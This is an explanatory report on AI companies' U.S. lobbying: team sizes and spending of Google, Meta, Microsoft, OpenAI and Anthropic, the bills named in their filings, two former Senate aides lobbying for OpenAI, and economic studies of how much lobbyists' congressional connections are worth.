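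A lobbyist's work can also shift toward AI without a new hire. In late 2025, Google's entry for labor and competition issues listed one bill, on online advertising. By the second quarter of 2026 it listed 24, half with "AI" in their names, mostly about training and jobs. Five of the six lobbyists named in the earlier entry were still listed, including Doherty.

Published counts of "AI lobbyists" should be treated as upper limits. Transformer counted 68 for Microsoft and 30 for Meta in early 2024, including people at outside firms. It included lobbyists whose filings mentioned AI, even if they also covered many other subjects, and acknowledged that companies do not have to break down their spending by issue. The same method gave 11 for OpenAI and five for Anthropic, when each had only one in-house lobbyist.

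### Team size and spending

The table below gives the size of each company's in-house team and its reported lobbying costs. A dash marks a total that would have to be added up from the company's quarterly reports.

| Company | In-house lobbyists | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 (late 2025) | About $14.5 million | $14.8 million | $3.17 million in the second quarter; $3.35 million in the fourth | $2.9 million in the first quarter |
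| Meta | 15 (early 2024); 13 (mid-2025) | At most about $19.5 million | $24.4 million | — | $7.1 million in the first quarter; nearly $6 million in the second |
| Microsoft | 13 (third quarter of 2025) | — | $2.56 million in the first quarter; $2.25 million in the fourth | $2.02 million in the third quarter | — |

Google's annual totals cover all of Alphabet and come from Issue One's *Big Tech Spent Record Sums on Lobbying Last Year* (2025), which reported a 2 percent increase from 2023 to 2024. The two quarterly amounts for 2025 cover only Google Client Services and come from Quiver Quantitative, a website that republishes filing data for investors. At that rate, Google would have spent about $13 million over the year, but the drop from Alphabet's 2024 total might only reflect the narrower coverage. Axios reported the first-quarter figures for 2026.

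Microsoft's quarterly spending was somewhat lower in 2025 than in 2024. The drop may mean little, since the amounts cover different quarters and come from different sources, Transformer and Legis1. Microsoft spent $2.56 million in early 2024, of which about $635,000 went to outside firms whose work included AI.

Meta's lobbying spending rose the most sharply, by more than a quarter in 2024. AI was probably not the main reason. *Meta Spends Record Lobbying Sum Amid TikTok Ban Debate* (2025), from Sludge, a news site that covers money in politics, linked the increase to the proposed ban on TikTok, Meta's rival, and to content moderation bills that Meta helped to block. Meta's spending that year peaked at $7.6 million in the quarter when the House first passed the TikTok measure.

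Google has seven lobbyists. Anthropic had at least that many by early 2026, although Google reported spending nearly twice as much in the first quarter of that year.

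## What the hires say and lobby for, and what their contacts are worth

Anthropic's lobbyists work largely on export controls, national security and jobs, judging by the bills the company names. OpenAI's reporting is vaguer. Neither company has to disclose what it wants from a bill, and the filings have no field for lobbyists' own opinions of AI risk. Researchers have estimated that a former aide's contacts in Congress can be worth more than $100,000 a year in fees, but their estimates cover only lobbyists at outside firms.

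### The bills and subjects in the filings

Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists twelve bills by number, along with the annual defense bill, the federal budget and a Commerce Department rule on exports of AI chips. Every bill appears in the general entries for the computer industry and science, which list all seven of the company's lobbyists. Most also appear in a narrower entry, and the table shows which lobbyists are listed in each of those.

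| Subject | Main bills named | Lobbyists in the narrower entry |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | MATCH Act; AI OVERWATCH Act; Chip Security Act | All seven |
| Military and intelligence | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act; Secure and Accountable Military AI Act; Intelligence Authorization Act | All seven |
| Jobs | Workforce Transparency Act; Economy of the Future Commission Act; AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Cimino, Graham, Maturo, Merkel, Powell |
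| Children online | GUARD Act; KIDS Act | Cimino, Graham |

The export-control and military bills share a single defense entry that lists the whole team, so the filing doesn't show who handled them.

It is also unclear whether any of this work concerns catastrophic risk. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists "AI safety standards" among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects that quarter. The filing mentions AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", reliability and oversight, any of which could include safety, but the word "safety" appears only in the name of a package of bills on children's internet use.

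OpenAI's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists no bills. A typical entry reads "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The science entry replaces copyright with privacy and lists contacts with the Commerce and Labor departments without giving their subject. The Lobbying Disclosure Act calls for bill numbers as far as practicable, which leaves filers considerable discretion. The two reports are also six months apart, so Congress may have been discussing more AI bills when Anthropic filed.

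A bill number on a lobbying disclosure form doesn't show a company's position, because the form has no box for support or opposition. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, for example, would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. A company that wanted stricter reporting would write the same line as one that wanted to defeat the bill. Anthropic usually writes "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" without identifying the provisions.

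Companies' public statements give some indication of their positions. Anthropic has called for stricter export controls, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, so it probably supports the general aim of the chip bills, though it may want changes to any of them. Critics sometimes claim more than the filings can support. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Sam Altman (2026) says OpenAI spent $1.02 million on lobbying in early 2026 "to stymie regulation". The amount comes from OpenAI's filing, but the purpose is the group's interpretation.

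### Two outside lobbyists and their former bosses

OpenAI hired the law firms DLA Piper and Akin in late 2023, and each put a former Senate aide on the account. The aides, Tony Samp and Reggie Babin, were outside lobbyists and never joined OpenAI's staff, but their work shows how a former boss's interests can overlap with a client's.

Samp, of DLA Piper, was previously a senior policy advisor to Senator Martin Heinrich. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which draws on federal filings, lists four bills under an engagement that included Samp and a colleague, Steven Phillips. One was Heinrich's CREATE AI Act of 2023, which would have given researchers access to a national pool of computing power and data. The others, from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar and Representative Ted Lieu, dealt with AI accountability, deceptive AI in elections and risk management in federal agencies.

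OpenAI was therefore paying a former Heinrich adviser's firm for lobbying that covered a Heinrich bill. The page doesn't show whether Samp worked on that bill or left it to Phillips, whether either of them contacted Heinrich's office, or what OpenAI wanted. As the sponsor, Heinrich didn't need persuading to support the bill, so if Samp's connection helped at all, it was more likely with the details of the text or judging which changes Heinrich would accept.

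Samp also had expertise that would have been useful no matter who sponsored the bill. According to DLA Piper, Samp was the founding director of the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus and the principal author of Heinrich's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a $2.2 billion proposal for a national AI strategy and research funding.

Babin's case involves a shared subject but no particular bill. Akin registered to lobby for OpenAI effective 21 November 2023, describing the work only as "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence". Babin had been chief counsel to Senator Schumer from 2020 to 2022, and Schumer was holding his closed AI forums that autumn. Any one-year restriction on Babin would have ended sometime in 2023.

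Two of the other three lobbyists on the registration had also worked in Congress. Ed Pagano had been chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy, and Casey Higgins had advised Speaker Paul Ryan on trade. Leahy and Ryan had both left Congress by then, so OpenAI was presumably paying for something besides access to them. Babin's entry in the Legal 500, a directory of law firms, advertises "deep relationships across Congress" and lists him as co-leader of Akin's AI policy work.

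### What they have said about AI

Babin was commenting on AI in the press before the OpenAI work began. In October 2023 he stressed AI's transformative potential and said the bigger question was "how significant those changes will be and how quickly we will experience them", according to Akin's *Law360 Quotes Reggie Babin on Potential Benefits of AI-Powered Tools in Lobbying* (2023). Around the start of November he told Fox's LiveNOW that the effect of President Biden's executive order on AI would depend on the kind of business, according to Akin's *FOX, Bloomberg Law Quote Reggie Babin on Biden AI EO* (2023). He was a senior counsel at Akin when he made these and all his later comments.

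Both lobbyists commented publicly on the AI policy roadmap that four senators, including their former bosses Schumer and Heinrich, published in May 2024. Babin discussed it on a Politico podcast, according to Akin's *Reggie Babin Discusses AI Roadmap with POLITICO Tech and Washington Post* (2024). The National Security Institute, where Samp is a visiting fellow, lists an article about the roadmap that Samp published on 21 May.

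In mid-2025 Samp, by then head of AI policy at DLA Piper, told the Financial Times that the US government was "not only a gigantic potential customer but also a public validator" of new technology. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, which repeats the quotation, identifies Samp as a lobbyist for OpenAI and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. That July Samp published an article in The Hill titled *Washington needs to get serious about robotics*, a subject of obvious interest to Boston Dynamics.

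The quoted remarks are about regulation, government purchasing and the pace of change, the subjects clients ask lobbyists about. None of them gives Babin's or Samp's view of how dangerous AI is.

Public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic executives are evidence of company policy, but they don't show what the companies' own lobbyists think about AI risk. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the company is promoting its economic proposals at the state level, where they have a better chance. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told Axios that most Americans want the government to act on issues such as model transparency and energy. Only articles, interviews, talks or testimony by Rimkunas, Dorn, Cimino and Merkel themselves could show their views.

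### What studies of lobbying fees have found

Samp had both contacts in Congress and expertise in AI policy, so we can't tell from that hire which one OpenAI was paying for. Comparing lobbyists' earnings doesn't settle the question either, because able people might earn a lot even without contacts in the Senate.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of connections from that of knowledge by studying what happens when a senator leaves office. A former aide still knows as much as before, but the connection has lost its value. Lobbyists who had worked for the departing senator saw an immediate and lasting 24 percent drop in revenue. *The Power of K Street*, their earlier summary of the research, put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist.

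Revenue fell abruptly when the senator left. If the explanation were instead that weaker aides work for weaker politicians and the two decline together, revenue would have fallen gradually. The economists also found that connections to senators were worth more than connections to representatives, and that connections to senior members were worth more than connections to junior ones.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) directly compares lobbyists' contacts with their expertise, using filings from 1999 to 2008 that named about 37,000 lobbyists. It counts lobbyists as connected to a politician if they donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work, by value, fell under the same issue every year.

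They then compared the prices of about 190,000 reports from outside lobbyists, allowing for the year, the issues and the size of the team. Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more when someone on the team had a connection to a politician working on the issue, and 3 to 5 percent more when the team included a relevant specialist. The average report was worth $63,200, so a connection added at least $5,056. A lobbyist typically worked on 23 or more reports a year, which brings the total to more than $116,000.

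Expertise still seemed to matter to the politicians, who apparently listen more readily to lobbyists from the other party who know the subject. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 26 percent of the specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17 percent of the nonspecialists.

The results for former aides as a group were weaker. Bertrand and colleagues found that, after allowing for connections and other background, teams of former aides cost no more than other teams, while teams of former White House staff cost about a fifth more. But donations are a poor guide to an aide's contacts, capturing only about 40 percent of the ties between former aides and their old bosses in the data that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used.

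In *Cashing In On Connections*, the political scientist Joshua McCrain counted the people who had shared a congressional office with a former aide and still worked in Congress during the aide's first year as a lobbyist. An aide with 128 such contacts brought in about $155,000 more that year than an aide with 70. McCrain later lowered the estimate to about $118,000. In the later analysis, once McCrain accounted for the seniority of the aide's last job, the staff network still made a difference, but a tie to a former boss made no clear difference. More capable aides may both know more people and win more business, so the network may not explain the whole difference in revenue.

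A newer study by Egerod and McCrain found that when a lobbyist leaves a firm for a government job, the firm's revenue rises by 36 percent, or roughly $320,000 a year. Connections to congressional offices were worth more than connections to executive agencies.

### Whether the findings apply to salaried staff

The dollar figures can't be applied to company employees because they come from fees that clients pay outside firms, whereas a company reports a single total for all its lobbying. Nobody can divide OpenAI's $890,000 for late 2025 among Dorn, Oswald, Park and Rimkunas. Nor would any filing show whether Rimkunas's contacts had become less useful to OpenAI if Senator Graham retired, though they might.

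In-house lobbyists may also do different work from outside lobbyists. Bertrand and colleagues describe a common view that in-house lobbyists follow Congress day to day and call in outside professionals when necessary. In their data, 38 percent of outside lobbyists had donated to a politician, more than twice the share among in-house lobbyists. If donations reflect contacts, in-house lobbyists either have fewer contacts or rely on them less.

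The studies suggest which contacts are likely to be useful. The evidence from departing senators suggests that Powell's connection to McMorris Rodgers was worth little by the time Anthropic hired Powell, because McMorris Rodgers had already left Congress. Merkel's connection to Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, should be worth much more. McCrain's results suggest that Powell's and Merkel's connections to the colleagues they had worked with matter more than their connections to the two members. Anthropic's hiring fits McCrain's results better, since the company advertised for people with relationships with committee staff and House Democrats rather than closeness to one particular member.

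### The critics' case and the replies

Critics argue that companies hire former officials to get favorable treatment. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, calls the revolving door a tool for getting the industry's wish list, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". Issue One (2026) says the industry is trying to entrench itself in the institutions meant to hold it accountable. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Most of them probably work for outside firms, because the known in-house teams are small.

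A prominent tally, Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts more than 100 people who held senior posts in the Biden administration and later joined the AI industry, which it defines broadly enough to include investment firms and consultancies. It doesn't count moves from Congress, so Merkel could qualify because of a year at the White House, but not because of twelve years with Murray. The group worries that these people may return to power under a future Democratic president. That concern applies less to former congressional aides, who are useful mainly because they know people still in Congress.

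The fee studies support part of the critics' case. Clients pay extra for contacts, so they presumably expect to gain from them. But the studies measure what lobbyists earn, not whether their contacts changed any law.

In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2020) found that members of Congress who employ future lobbyists get more legislation through, especially in those aides' last terms in Congress. These members also sponsor more bills on health and commerce, the subjects that lobbying clients raise most, and give lobbying firms more access. The prospect of a lobbying job may therefore affect an aide's work before the aide leaves. The study found an association across Congress as a whole and did not examine AI bills or companies.

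Lobbyists usually reply that clients pay for their knowledge. In a 1989 survey that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite, lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and procedure above personal connections, though they had an obvious reason to say so. Their argument is more convincing for knowledge of procedure, which a company new to Washington needs, than for knowledge of technology.

Another defense is that Congress needs technical knowledge it doesn't have. In Roll Call's *Book Explores How Lobbyists Fill a Void in Congress* (2017), the political scientist Timothy LaPira described a "vacuum" of expertise that former officials were filling as lobbyists, but LaPira warned that this would lead to worse policy. Former aides also probably supply little technical knowledge themselves. Those at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly came from legal, legislative and communications jobs, so they are better placed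 to bring a company's engineers to the right office than to explain the technology. Bertrand and colleagues similarly noticed that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even when they lobbied on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

Aides are also free to change jobs, and many have good reason to. McCrain found that their pay had fallen after inflation and that fewer of them were doing more work. LegiStorm (2026) counted a record 866 members and aides who went from Congress to lobbying in 2025, 60 percent more than the year before. The AI companies' known hires are a tiny fraction of that number. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some officials out of government, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI, or at least jobs that don't involve lobbying.
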